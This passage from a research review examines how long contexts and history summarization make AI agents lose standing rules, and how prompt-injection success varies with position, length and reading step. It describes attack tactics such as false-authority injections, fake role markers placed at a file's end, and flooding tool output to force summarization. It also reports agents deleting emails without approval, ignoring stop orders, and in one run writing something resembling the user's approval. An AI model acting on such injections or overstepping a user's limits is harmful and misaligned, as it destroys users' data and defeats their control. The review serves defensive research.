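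Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested the attention account more directly by changing the attention calculation. They computed attention to the instruction and to the rest of the conversation separately, then gave the instruction a fixed weight of 60%, regardless of length. In 50-turn conversations with a violation planted near the end, this raised Gemma2 27B's compliance from 31.8% to 81.2%. It lowered the smaller Gemma 7B's compliance from 57.5% to 38.9%, mainly because the model often declined to answer. The larger model's gain fits the attention account but doesn't prove it, since extra weight on an instruction could also compensate for some other cause.

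Distance may matter separately from total length. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that padding after the task does more harm because it puts a long gap between the instruction and the work. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *SEQUOR*, where they ran 50-turn conversations with 11 models and found that compliance with a single style rule fell by 26% on average between the first and last turns. When the user replaced the rule partway through, compliance returned to its initial level, even after 40 turns. If total length alone explained the decline, compliance with a rule introduced that late should have started lower.

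However, eviction may explain some of the decline in Canaverde and colleagues' study. When a conversation outgrew a model's window, their software kept only the most recent part, so the original rule may no longer have been in the prompt. The effect of Gamage's added tools is also hard to explain by distance. Harnesses such as Codex put tool descriptions before the conversation. If Gamage's software did the same, the added tools did not move the policy file any further from the response.

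A third proposal is that models see few very long tasks in training. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this may explain the collapse of Grok 4 Fast, but they could not test it without access to the model's internals. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, found that briefly training Qwen3-4B on the text it had to read raised its scores on parts of two long-context benchmarks by 12.6 and 14.1 points. Those benchmarks test how well a model uses information, so the result does not show that the same training would help a model keep following an instruction.

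Models also imitate their own earlier responses. Robinette and colleagues filled the history with responses that either followed or broke a rule. Whether those responses followed the rule mattered more than whether the user stated it once or at every turn. An early violation can therefore lead to later ones. This imitation can also make length look more harmful than it is, because a longer conversation contains more of the model's own mistakes. Gamage could not separate this effect from dilution.

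In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) attributes failures on long tasks to the number of steps rather than the length of the prompt. If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r to the power H. Across 10,664 runs, shortening the history made success rates fall faster as tasks got longer. But shortening it also removed some of the agent's earlier reasoning, and Mittal never added irrelevant text, so the study does not test whether bulk text weakens an instruction.

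*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found no clear link between token count and compliance with rules in 530 runs under conversational pressure. Average run length ranged from about 4,300 to 20,000 tokens, depending on the model, so the result is weak evidence about an agent with 100,000 tokens of logs in its prompt.

### Results on newer models

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, October 2026) reports results for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. The user stated a rule at the start of a conversation and then asked related questions without repeating it. On average, 90.9% of responses at turn 3 both answered the question and obeyed the rule, and 90.0% did at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, averaging 62.4% and losing 10 percentage points between those turns.

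The conversations were short and involved no tools, so they don't show how well these models keep following a rule after long tool outputs. The models also predate Claude Fable 5.2.

Zhu and Yuan also checked whether the models had lost track of the rule. They copied each conversation up to the same point and asked the model in the copy to restate the rule. The model could do so in 88.6% of the failures they identified. Asking an agent whether it remembers a rule is therefore a poor test of whether it will obey.

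### Repeating the rules

If distance weakens a rule, the harness can repeat it closer to the model's next action. Gamage writes in the abstract that this restores compliance, but reports no experiment that tests it.

Robinette and colleagues tested software that repeated the rule whenever the model broke it. At 50 turns, this raised Gemma2 27B's compliance from 31.8% to 76.4%, but most of the gain came from style rules, which went from 1.5% to 87.7%. Compliance with rules about security and alignment, such as never revealing a password, rose only from 58.0% to 66.7%. In the smaller Gemma 7B, compliance with the security and alignment rules fell from 66.7% to 62.0%.

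Reminders can backfire when the rule forbids a word, because they repeat the word. In one variant, the software explained the mistake, supplied a corrected response and restated the rule. This lowered Gemma 7B's compliance with security and alignment rules at 10 turns from 60.7% to 44.0%. The two models tested are old, and the conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, which is shorter than many single tool outputs.

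Wang and colleagues' 99.7% result shows that a recently stated rule can be very effective in a newer model, at least after a short history. Restating a rule worked less well in a simulated inbox, where the user had told an agent not to delete anything without permission. After a summary replaced the history, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. Restating the rule reduced this to 13.

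Two studies compare ways to remind a model of its instructions. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which tested how well models keep to an assigned character, restating the full description worked slightly better than a short prompt to recall it, though this result is tentative. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends a short reminder of the one relevant rule just before the agent makes a decision. In early experiments, the agent's developers saw higher compliance when reminders were sent as user messages rather than system messages.

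The harness should remind the model of the rules instead of asking the model to list them. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B in conversations where the user's rules changed over time, and the model's compliance fell from 88.7% at the first turn to 65.3% at the eighth. Asking the model to list the rules in force before each answer made compliance worse, and its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time. A larger model would probably do better, but storing a copy of the rules, as in pinning, avoids relying on the model to reconstruct them.

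Counting turns is a poor way to schedule reminders for an agent that uses tools. Gamage calculates that Mistral Large 3's safe turn depth is equivalent to about 15,000 tokens, and a single tool output at Claude Code's default cap of 25,000 tokens would exceed that. A harness could instead repeat the rules after any large output and before any risky action. Repeating 300 tokens of rules after every 10,000 tokens of other text would lengthen the prompt by only 3%.

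Some rules can be enforced without relying on the model's attention. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that must avoid an obstacle. The harness stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation, and its tools plan and check each route before the arm moves, so the length of the prompt doesn't affect the check. Software can likewise block a delete command until the user approves it. *StateGate* states that this protection is complete only when the software alone decides whether an action complies, which is not possible for every rule.

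## How length and position affect injected instructions

Long text can make a model less likely to follow a legitimate rule, and it might do the same to an attacker's instruction. An attacker who buries an injection in a long document could therefore cause the model to miss it as well as the defenses. Whether the extra text affects the model or the defenses more depends on where the text goes and how the defenses work.

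Researchers measure this with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. But an agent can't follow an injection that it never reads. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, therefore split the rate into two parts:

ASR = R × C

R is the share of trials in which the agent opens the file containing the injection, and C is the share of those trials in which it complies. If an agent opens the file in half of its trials and complies in 40% of those, the attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. Some studies report the ASR and others only C, so their results can seem to conflict when they don't.

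### Injections in long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The attacker wanted a model reviewing a research paper to rate it highly, one screening a résumé to shortlist the candidate, one reviewing a code change to approve it, or one summarizing an email thread to include a link. Each model received the whole document in one call, so R was always 1.

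Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The most effective simple injections falsely claimed to come from someone in authority, such as the conference's organizers. They succeeded against this model in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. Larger models resisted only somewhat better. The success rate against GPT-4.1 was at least 68% on every task, and against GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, it averaged 61% across the four tasks, compared with 8% when there was no injection.

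The rate without an injection matters because models sometimes do what the attacker wants anyway. GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the code changes when nobody had tampered with them. The simplest injection had almost no effect, raising the rate to 30%.

Liu and colleagues also tested defenses. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of the Llama model that its developers trained to ignore injected instructions. PromptLocate is a method for finding an injection and removing it before the model reads the document. On three benchmarks with short inputs, attacks succeeded against these defenses in at most 1% of cases. On the long synthetic documents they succeeded far more often:

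| Task | No defense | MetaSecAlign 8B | PromptLocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| Email summary | 97% | 40% | 45% |
| Code review | 94% | 71% | 47% |

The contrast between benchmarks doesn't prove that length caused the defenses to fail, because the tasks differ too. A request for a high rating resembles the work the user requested, and a model may be more likely to follow it than an unrelated order to send money. The attacks may also differ. Liu and colleagues say they compared the benchmarks under one attack that combines several older tricks, but the averages for their own benchmark match their results for a different attack, false authority.

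### Position within a document or tool output

In the same benchmark, the researchers moved the injection within each document. In code review, the attack success rate was 53% with the injection on the first line, 85% in the middle of the code, and 87% on the last line. With 100 documents per task, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the first and last lines.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, ran a similar test on agents. They built 30 long tasks in which an agent reads many kinds of text, including code, emails, web pages and chat messages, and they kept the wording of each injection fixed while changing its place. They report C, counting only the runs in which the agent read the injection. Day and colleagues also report C for injections in a README file, the introductory document of a code repository. The table shows how success changed with position:

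| Test | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, code review | Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Liu and colleagues, email summary | Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Guo and colleagues, general tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, office workflows | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
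| Day and colleagues, plain instruction | gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Day and colleagues, imitation of role markers | gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 7% | 20% |

The end is usually the most effective position, but Day and colleagues found that this can depend on the type of injection. A plain instruction worked best at the start of the file, while an injection that imitated the markers separating system messages from other text worked best at the end. They suggest that by the end of a README, the model has come to treat plain text as documentation, but the imitation markers make the last lines look like a new system message.

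Part of the plain instruction's decline could be due to the agent not reading to the end of the file. Its tool for reading files returned 200 lines at a time by default, and the researchers counted an injection as reached once the agent had opened the file. An agent that never read the last lines would therefore count as one that read the injection and ignored it. The imitation markers' 20% success rate shows that the agent reached the end in at least some runs. The absolute success rates are also uncertain, because another experiment with README injections on the same ten repositories had an overall success rate of 25.7%, well above most of the position results.

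*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how an injection's position within a single tool response affects its success. The researchers' software generated 28 simulated environments, with tasks that took an agent about 16 steps on average. A tool response in these environments has several text fields that an outsider can write to, and injections succeeded more often in the last such field than in earlier ones. The researchers used only one type of attack in this test, so the result may not apply to others.

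*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports an exception to the tendency for injections to work best at the end. The study tested attempts to plant false memories in an assistant through a document, with a defense that marks outside text as untrusted. Attempts to change Kimi-K2.6's later behavior succeeded in 53% to 61% of cases when the injection was inside the document, but in only 6% when it came before the document and 3% when it came after. For GPT-5.5, the rates ranged from 3% to 8%. The attack was designed to get past this particular defense, so this effect of position may not hold without it.

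Injections usually work better at the end, probably because they are then among the last things the model reads before it acts. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* by rearranging the prompt. In the standard layout, the tool descriptions are in the system prompt and the newest tool output comes at the end. They moved the descriptions after that output, which kept the amount of text about the same but put the injection much further from the end. On simulated banking tasks, the injection typically ended 96% of the way through the prompt before the change and 26% of the way through after it.

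The attack success rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 48% to 29% on the banking tasks and from 68% to 54% on tasks in a workplace chat system. The agent also became less likely to act on an injection immediately. Among the banking runs in which the agent complied, the share in which it did so in the same step as reading the injection fell from 29% to 7% after the change.

This is good evidence that an injection's position in the whole prompt matters even when the length stays the same. But the change also moved the tool descriptions closer to the model's response, which could affect its choices in other ways. Jia and colleagues ran this test on only one small model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

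Injected instructions tend to work best at the end of a long output, and truncation can add to this advantage. A harness that cuts the middle of the output, as Gumloop's does, keeps the last lines.

### When the agent reads the injection

An injection's success can also depend on the step at which the agent encounters it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varied the injection's position from the first to the fifth tool output in 20 simulated tasks. The attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% at the first output to zero at the fourth and fifth.

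Most of this decline came from agents that finished before they reached the injection. Each task needed at most three tools, and the agent could often answer after one. Rashidi's counts make it possible to separate R from C:

| Tool output with the injection | Runs that reached it (R) | Successful attacks | Success among those runs (C) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 | 67% | 60% |
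| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 57% | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 29% | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

When the injection moved from the first tool output to the second, the attack success rate fell by two thirds, but compliance among agents that reached the injection fell only from 67% to 57%. Compliance may fall further at later steps, but seven runs or fewer are too few to tell. Rashidi also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which never complied. With the injection in the first output, it answered nine of the 20 tasks without using a tool, so its score partly reflects injections it never saw.

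Rashidi concludes that cleaning only the first tool output would stop 67% of the successful attacks, because 12 of the 18 were injected there. The figure depends on testing every position equally often with very short tasks, and cleaning the first output would not stop an attacker who controls a later one.

Mou and colleagues also found that injections were more effective when the agent read them earlier, this time in much longer tasks. They put the injections in places the agent had read during a normal run, so it was less likely to miss them, though an agent under attack can still take a different route. An early injection stays in the prompt for more of the task, which gives the agent more chances to act on it. The earliest available place may also be a different kind of text from a later one, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of timing.

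Guo and colleagues controlled for this by asking GPT-5.4 to read the same four sources in every possible order. Over 1,440 runs, agents that read the injection complied with it 6.8% of the time when its source came first, 3.5% when it came second, 5.4% when it came third and 4.9% when it came fourth. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the test shows no clear effect of reading order. It covered only one task, and with rates this low it could have missed a modest effect.

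The kind of source made more difference in their coding tasks. GPT-5.4 followed an injection in a README or to-do file 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same text in a code or data file. Researchers who move an injection from a README to a data file to change the step at which the model reads it could therefore mistake the effect of the source for the effect of timing.

### One injection in five places

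Imagine a support agent whose prompt is 6,000 tokens long before it uses any tools. It reads a customer's ticket of 2,000 tokens, a log of 10,000 and a help page of 2,000, in that order. An attacker can put a 100-token injection in one of these texts, and that length is included in the text's total. Ignoring the short tool requests that the model writes, the prompt looks like this when the agent first reads the injection:

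| Injection's place | Step | Prompt length | Text after the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the ticket | 1 | 8,000 | 1,900 |
| End of the ticket | 1 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Start of the help page | 3 | 20,000 | 1,900 |
| Start of the ticket, with 12,000 tokens of old messages already in the prompt | 1 | 20,000 | 1,900 |
| Start of the ticket, with 12,000 tokens of padding at the ticket's end | 1 | 20,000 | 13,900 |

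Moving the injection from the start to the end of the ticket changes only its position. Most of the position tests suggest that this move would probably help the attacker. Adding old messages before the ticket changes only the total length.

Moving the injection to the help page changes both the step and the length. It also changes R if the agent sometimes solves the problem without opening that page. Suppose the agent always reads the ticket but opens the help page in only 35% of runs, and complies 40% of the time once it has read the injection. The attack success rate (ASR) would be 40% for the ticket and 14% for the help page, even though the agent complies equally often once it has read the injection in either place. To test the effect of the step itself, a researcher should compare the help page with the ticket that follows the old messages, so that the prompt lengths are equal, and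 count only runs in which the agent read the injection.

Padding at the end of the ticket is the easiest kind for an outsider to add. It makes the prompt longer, which may weaken a warning in the system prompt, but it also puts the injection further from the end, so the injection loses the advantage of being the last thing the model reads.

The agent studies' results are therefore compatible. An injection can work better near the end of a tool response. It can also work better in an early response than in a later one that the agent may never request. Among the responses the agent does read, order makes little difference.

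### The effect of length alone

Liu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by giving the model only a paper's abstract, then the abstract with two sections, then the full paper. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 2% to 78% against MetaSecAlign 8B, and from 13% to 19% to 45% against PromptLocate. But for every defense tested, the full-paper figure matches the benchmark's average over all four tasks. For paper review alone, the figures are 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B and 56% for PromptLocate. The increase from two sections to the full paper therefore appears to mix in other tasks, and the increase from the abstract to two sections is too small to establish an effect. The true increase may be larger than the published one, but there isn't enough data here to tell.

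A better comparison comes from Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*. They took 694 questions with short passages and had a model expand each passage to about 4,000 words on the same subject, keeping the question and the sentence with the answer. That is roughly 5,400 tokens. The table shows the average ASR over five types of injection, without a defense and with a defense that repeats the user's request after the passage:

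| Model | No defense, short | No defense, long | Request repeated, short | Request repeated, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.2% | 87.4% | 61.6% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 75.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.5% | 73.5% | 32.6% | 27.7% |

Without a defense, the added text made little difference. Repeating the request after the passage worked slightly better as a defense when passages were long. Warning the model before the passage not to follow instructions in it worked much worse, and the injection success rate rose from 43.1% to 81.4%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to dilution of the warning. The difference between the two defenses supports their explanation, because a request repeated after the passage stays close to the model's response however long the passage is. The added text may also have changed the injection's distance from the end, so the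 comparison may not isolate length completely.

Length helped the attacker more when the attack was designed around the defense. Phan and colleagues built a filter that keeps only the sentences most relevant to the question, then tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked and planted two passages on the document's subject, one near each end. On Llama-3.1-70B, the attack succeeded against the filter in 4.8% of short documents and 23.2% of long ones. Against the repeated request, it succeeded in 16.3% of short documents and 39.8% of long ones.

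The evidence on length is weaker for agents. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tested 2,000 to 16,000 tokens of filler and found that attacks had the highest average success at 8,000, though results varied by environment. Guo and colleagues compared 15 files of different lengths and found that attacks were slightly less successful in longer files. The correlation was −0.34, but with so few files, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 22% of the time.

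They also found that compliance fell from 23.8% in single coding tasks to 10.7% when they combined four or five tasks into one. The combined tasks gave the agent more legitimate work as well as more text to read, so length may not be the cause of the drop.

Comparing results across benchmarks can't replace a controlled test. GPT-5.6 followed injections in 61% of cases in LongPIBench but in at most 0.6% in the agent tests of Guo and colleagues. LongPIBench's long documents could explain some of that gap, but its injections were also requests for a favorable judgment, while those in the agent tests were requests for actions such as deleting files or sending money. The agent tests also used one fixed style of injection. When the researchers trained another model to write injections, its success rate against GPT-5.4 reached 33.3%, while three standard styles had never succeeded.

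If a study runs each task only once at each length, random variation between runs can also hide a small effect of length or look like one. Jia and colleagues repeated the same tasks and found that, when models reasoned before acting, two runs gave the same result in only 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task.

On this evidence, length alone does not reliably make a model more or less likely to follow an injection. Long text can make a defense fail, however, especially one that relies on a warning placed before the text. None of these comparisons used the hundreds of thousands of tokens needed to flood a large context window, so the effect at that scale is unknown.

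## How standing rules are lost when the history is summarized

When a harness compacts a session's history and the summary omits a standing rule, the agent continues its work without that rule.

### The compaction algorithm

The harness measures the history before each call to the model. Compaction starts when the history reaches a set fraction of the window, α:

history length ≥ α × context window

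With a window of 128,000 tokens and α at 0.8, that happens at about 102,000 tokens. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, describe what happens next in a small coding agent built at Microsoft Research:

1. The harness removes the oldest turns until the rest fits a budget. The budget is the window minus the summary instruction and minus a further 20% of the window, which it reserves for the summary.
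2. It adds the summary instruction at the end, and the model that has been doing the task writes the summary.
3. It builds a new history from the system messages, the original task statement, a note that a summary follows, and the summary.
4. It discards everything else and calls the model again.

In a window of 32,768 tokens, the reserve takes 6,553. If the instruction takes about 60, the budget is roughly 26,150. An agent that compacts only when its window is full would therefore drop about 6,600 tokens of its oldest work before the summarizer read anything. The new history is 90% to 96% shorter than the old one, or 1,300 to 3,300 tokens.

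This procedure preserves rules in the original task statement word for word. A rule the agent reads in a project file early in its work may be lost before it reaches the summarizer, and a later rule survives only if the summary includes it.

Smaller windows also mean more rounds of compaction. With a 16,384-token window, Kim and colleagues' agent compacted its history in 87% of attempts, and the median number of compactions in those attempts was four. With 65,536 tokens, it did so in 4% of attempts, usually once. Each new summary condenses the previous one, so losses can accumulate. If a rule had an independent 90% chance of surviving each round, it would survive four rounds 66% of the time.

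The agent solved as many tasks with compaction and a window of about 64,000 tokens as it did with 131,000. This is weak evidence that the summaries were good, because few attempts needed one, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether rules survived. They also found that compaction can fail to run without anyone noticing, because the model hits its hard limit first if the trigger is set higher than that limit. An operator who tests whether rules survive should therefore check that compaction ran.

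### Why summaries omit rules

Many summaries are written to help the agent continue the task. Wang and colleagues reproduce a default prompt from Anthropic that asks for whatever would help the model make progress, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. A rule such as "Do not delete anything until I say so" fits none of these categories, so a summary can omit it and still seem complete. If the agent has obeyed the rule so far, the history may contain nothing that draws attention to it.

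But the wording of the prompt is only part of the problem. Kim and colleagues' instruction mentions constraints, and the summary prompt from Pi, a programming toolkit that the agent OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences. Wang and colleagues found that summaries written with Pi's prompt can still omit rules.

Rules may also be lost because the summary has too little room for them. In the tests, summaries stayed between about 300 and 860 tokens whether the history was 10,000 tokens long or 100,000. A summary of the longer history therefore had to cover ten times as much material in roughly the same space.

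The researchers also added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt, telling the summarizer to preserve every lasting rule from the user. Summaries of long chat histories then kept more of the rules, but still lost most of them. The share that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b as the summarizer, and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### The deleted emails

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent she ran on a Mac mini at home, had been deleting her inbox against her instructions. The post drew nearly 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

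Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account. Yue had told the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction.

Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to move old emails to the trash. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked what it was doing and then told it to stop three times, but it continued until she reached the computer and shut it down. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" would have halted the agent. All three of her orders contained other words, which may be why they failed.

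Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which draws on Henry Chandonnet's report for Business Insider, says only that it attempted to delete emails.

The cause is less certain than the deletions. Yue inferred that the rule was lost in compaction, but none of these accounts includes the summary or the prompt that the agent received afterward. The inference is plausible because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. VelvetShark, also diagnosing the incident from outside, says in a later guide to OpenClaw's memory that the instruction existed only in the conversation, not in a file.

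Other details complicate the explanation. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did. This is weak evidence, because her question mentioned the instruction and a model can produce a plausible confession. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but told a commenter that she might have missed one. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving emails in other accounts when Yue asked it to check this one, so it may have applied the earlier permission to the new inbox.

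An ordinary inbox was long enough to trigger compaction, with no attacker involved. An outsider could also try to trigger it by sending a lot of text.

### Recreating the incident

Wang and colleagues used the simulated inbox mentioned earlier to test whether compaction could cause this behavior. They gave a gpt-oss-120b agent the inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, with an instruction much like Yue's. The delete tool required no approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard against deletion. The harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens using Pi's prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never authorized a deletion.

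The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 sessions. In one of these, the summary had replaced the request for suggestions with a task to delete promotional emails and spam, and the agent deleted ten emails.

The strongest evidence that the missing rule mattered comes from comparing sessions after compaction:

| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
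|---|---|---|
| Kept the rule | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Lost the rule | 75 | 28 (37%) |

The comparison with the period before compaction is weaker. The 100 sessions came from only 20 histories, each continued with five different phrases, such as "Keep going." The zero therefore represents 20 separate runs and is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers also had no group in which the agent worked past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some deletions might have occurred simply because the agent was further into the job.

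Restating the rule after compaction did not prevent every deletion, and 13 sessions still had at least one. In one of these, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How often summaries keep a rule

The inbox experiment used one rule and one summarizer. To test more, Wang and colleagues built CONPACT, a set of 15 rules inserted into long histories. The rules covered what the agent may do, what information it may reveal, how it must work, which of several equally good options it should choose, and how it should format its answers. By default, the rule was in the first user message and began "For the rest of this session."

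Retention is the share of cases in which the rule is still in the compacted history, even if the wording has changed. GPT-5.4 judged this, and agreed with a human reviewer on all 50 cases in a sample. The table shows retention when a language model wrote the summary:

| Summarizer | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
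| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The researchers also tested two methods that don't write a summary, and both lost nearly every rule. One keeps the last five turns, and the other, LLMLingua-2, uses a small model to delete less important words.

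Average retention across all eight methods was 17%, but it varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%, even though its histories were 220,000 tokens long and the others were 100,000. The other models averaged 6%. With Pi's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept most rules in the histories that resemble an agent's work. A more capable summarizer may therefore avoid much of the loss, but the researchers didn't test a larger model as a summarizer.

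The chat results may also exaggerate the problem, because each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, compared with about seven sessions in each tool-use history.

A second test used 126 rules that people had written in real GitHub issues and the records of agents working on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the rules, though this test did not include GPT-5.4-mini. Each rule came from the user's only message, so a harness like Kim and colleagues', which restores the original task statement after each compaction, would have kept them all. It might not have helped Yue, who gave the instruction while the agent was already working.

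### Whether the agent still obeys

Compliance is the share of trials in which the model obeys the rule. In CONPACT, the model chooses between two responses to a new request, one of which breaks the rule. Some models would choose the permitted response anyway, so Wang and colleagues adjust for this with a measure they call effective retention:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the rule) ÷ (compliance with the rule placed last − compliance without the rule)

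A value of 1 means the model complies as often as when the rule comes right after the summary, and 0 means it complies no more often than if the user had never stated the rule.

For gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt on tool-use histories, compliance was 46.1% without the rule, 98.4% with the rule placed last, and 60.7% after compaction. The rule therefore raised compliance by 52.3 points when placed last but by only 14.6 points after compaction, an effective retention of about 28%.

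The same calculation for the full history, before compaction, gives only 36%, because compliance was 65.1%. Most of the shortfall therefore existed while the rule was still in the prompt, which suggests dilution. Compaction increased the shortfall somewhat. LLMLingua-2 kept none of the rules in these histories and still scored 7.5%, so small differences in the score mean little.

Keeping a rule in the summary doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. With Pi's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's summaries of research histories kept 98.0% of the rules, but the model answering the requests complied in only 85.7% of cases. It complied in 99.0% of cases when the rule came last.

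Losing a rule doesn't always lead to a violation. On the rules from GitHub, compliance after compaction was 80% to 86%, even though most of the rules were missing. The agent may have left traces of a rule in its earlier work, or the rule may have described what the agent would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because they had no version of those sessions without the rule.

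### Length, location, repetition and phrasing

Shorter histories lose fewer rules. On tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. The rule's location matters too, as these results for gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt show:

| History length | Rule in first user message | Middle | Last user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| 100,000 tokens | 36% | 57% | 80% |

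Wang and colleagues attribute both effects to the distance between the rule and the summary instruction, which comes at the end of the history. Halving the history brings an early rule much closer to that instruction and a late rule only slightly closer, and retention improved more for early rules.

Compacting earlier, at 50,000 tokens, may not protect the rules, because it means compacting more often. If a rule had a 59% chance of surviving each compaction, it would survive two in a row about 35% of the time, almost the same as its chance of surviving one compaction at 100,000 tokens. The measurements cover only single compactions, so the real result over a whole session could be better or worse.

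In a test on chat histories with gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, retention of a rule rose quickly as the number of repetitions went from one to ten, and leveled off at around 30 repetitions.

The wording of a rule also affects whether the summarizer keeps it. With the same summarizer and prompt on tool-use histories, the summaries kept 9.1% of plainly worded rules. Retention rose to 18.5% when the rule began "For the rest of this session," to 22.0% when the user called it an important constraint, and to 24.1% with both. Users can easily make these changes, but even with the best wording, the summarizer left out about three quarters of the rules.

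Rules about how to work, such as always searching the web before answering, generally survived least often. Preferences, such as using metric units, tended to survive most often, but gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt still kept only 36% of preferences on average.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the rules separate from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a list. It also receives the assistant's previous message so it can interpret requests such as "do that going forward." After each compaction, the harness puts the list at the end of the summary, which is a form of pinning.

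The list kept 93.7% of the rules in tool-use histories, 95.1% in research and 90.3% in chat. Adding it to the summary raised compliance from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%, without any change to the main model or the summarizer.

The small model takes little processing time because it skips tool outputs, which make up most of an agent's history. It took 0.03 seconds for a research history with one user message and at most 12.93 seconds for a chat history, or about 0.05 seconds per message at the average of 257 messages. However, the operator must run this second model alongside the main one, and the researchers ran theirs on a workstation graphics card.

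The figure of over 90% comes from rules that the researchers wrote and labeled as lasting for the whole session. They report no results for the extractor on the GitHub rules or in the inbox experiment. It might well miss an instruction like Yue's "Don't action until I tell you to." The model is prompted to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task, and to record a rule only if it would clearly still hold when the user asked about something unrelated several turns later.

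Rules about actions, such as bans on sending messages without approval, were also the type the extractor missed most often. It kept 88.2% of them on average and 82.7% in chat. Because it reads only user messages, it can't record a rule from a policy file that the agent opens. But this also keeps out false rules that an attacker plants in a web page, unless the user pastes them into a message.

Wang and colleagues describe how the extractor adds rules, but not how it removes them. If a user says "wait for my approval" and later gives it, the list could still include the instruction to wait. They also don't report how often the extractor records something that isn't a lasting rule. A list full of old or mistaken entries could make an agent refuse legitimate work.

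The compliance tests put the new request directly after the list, but in a real session tool outputs would again accumulate between the rule and the agent's next action. Restating the rule did not prevent every deletion in the inbox experiment, so even a perfect list probably would not have done so.

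## How bulk tool output can push standing rules out

Compaction happens during ordinary work, but an attacker who controls only what a tool returns can also trigger it. If the new summary omits a standing rule, the attacker has removed that rule without touching the system prompt, the harness or the model. The attacker can try to cause the omission by flooding the context with output, or by including text addressed to the model that writes the summary.

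### Volume and summarizer injection

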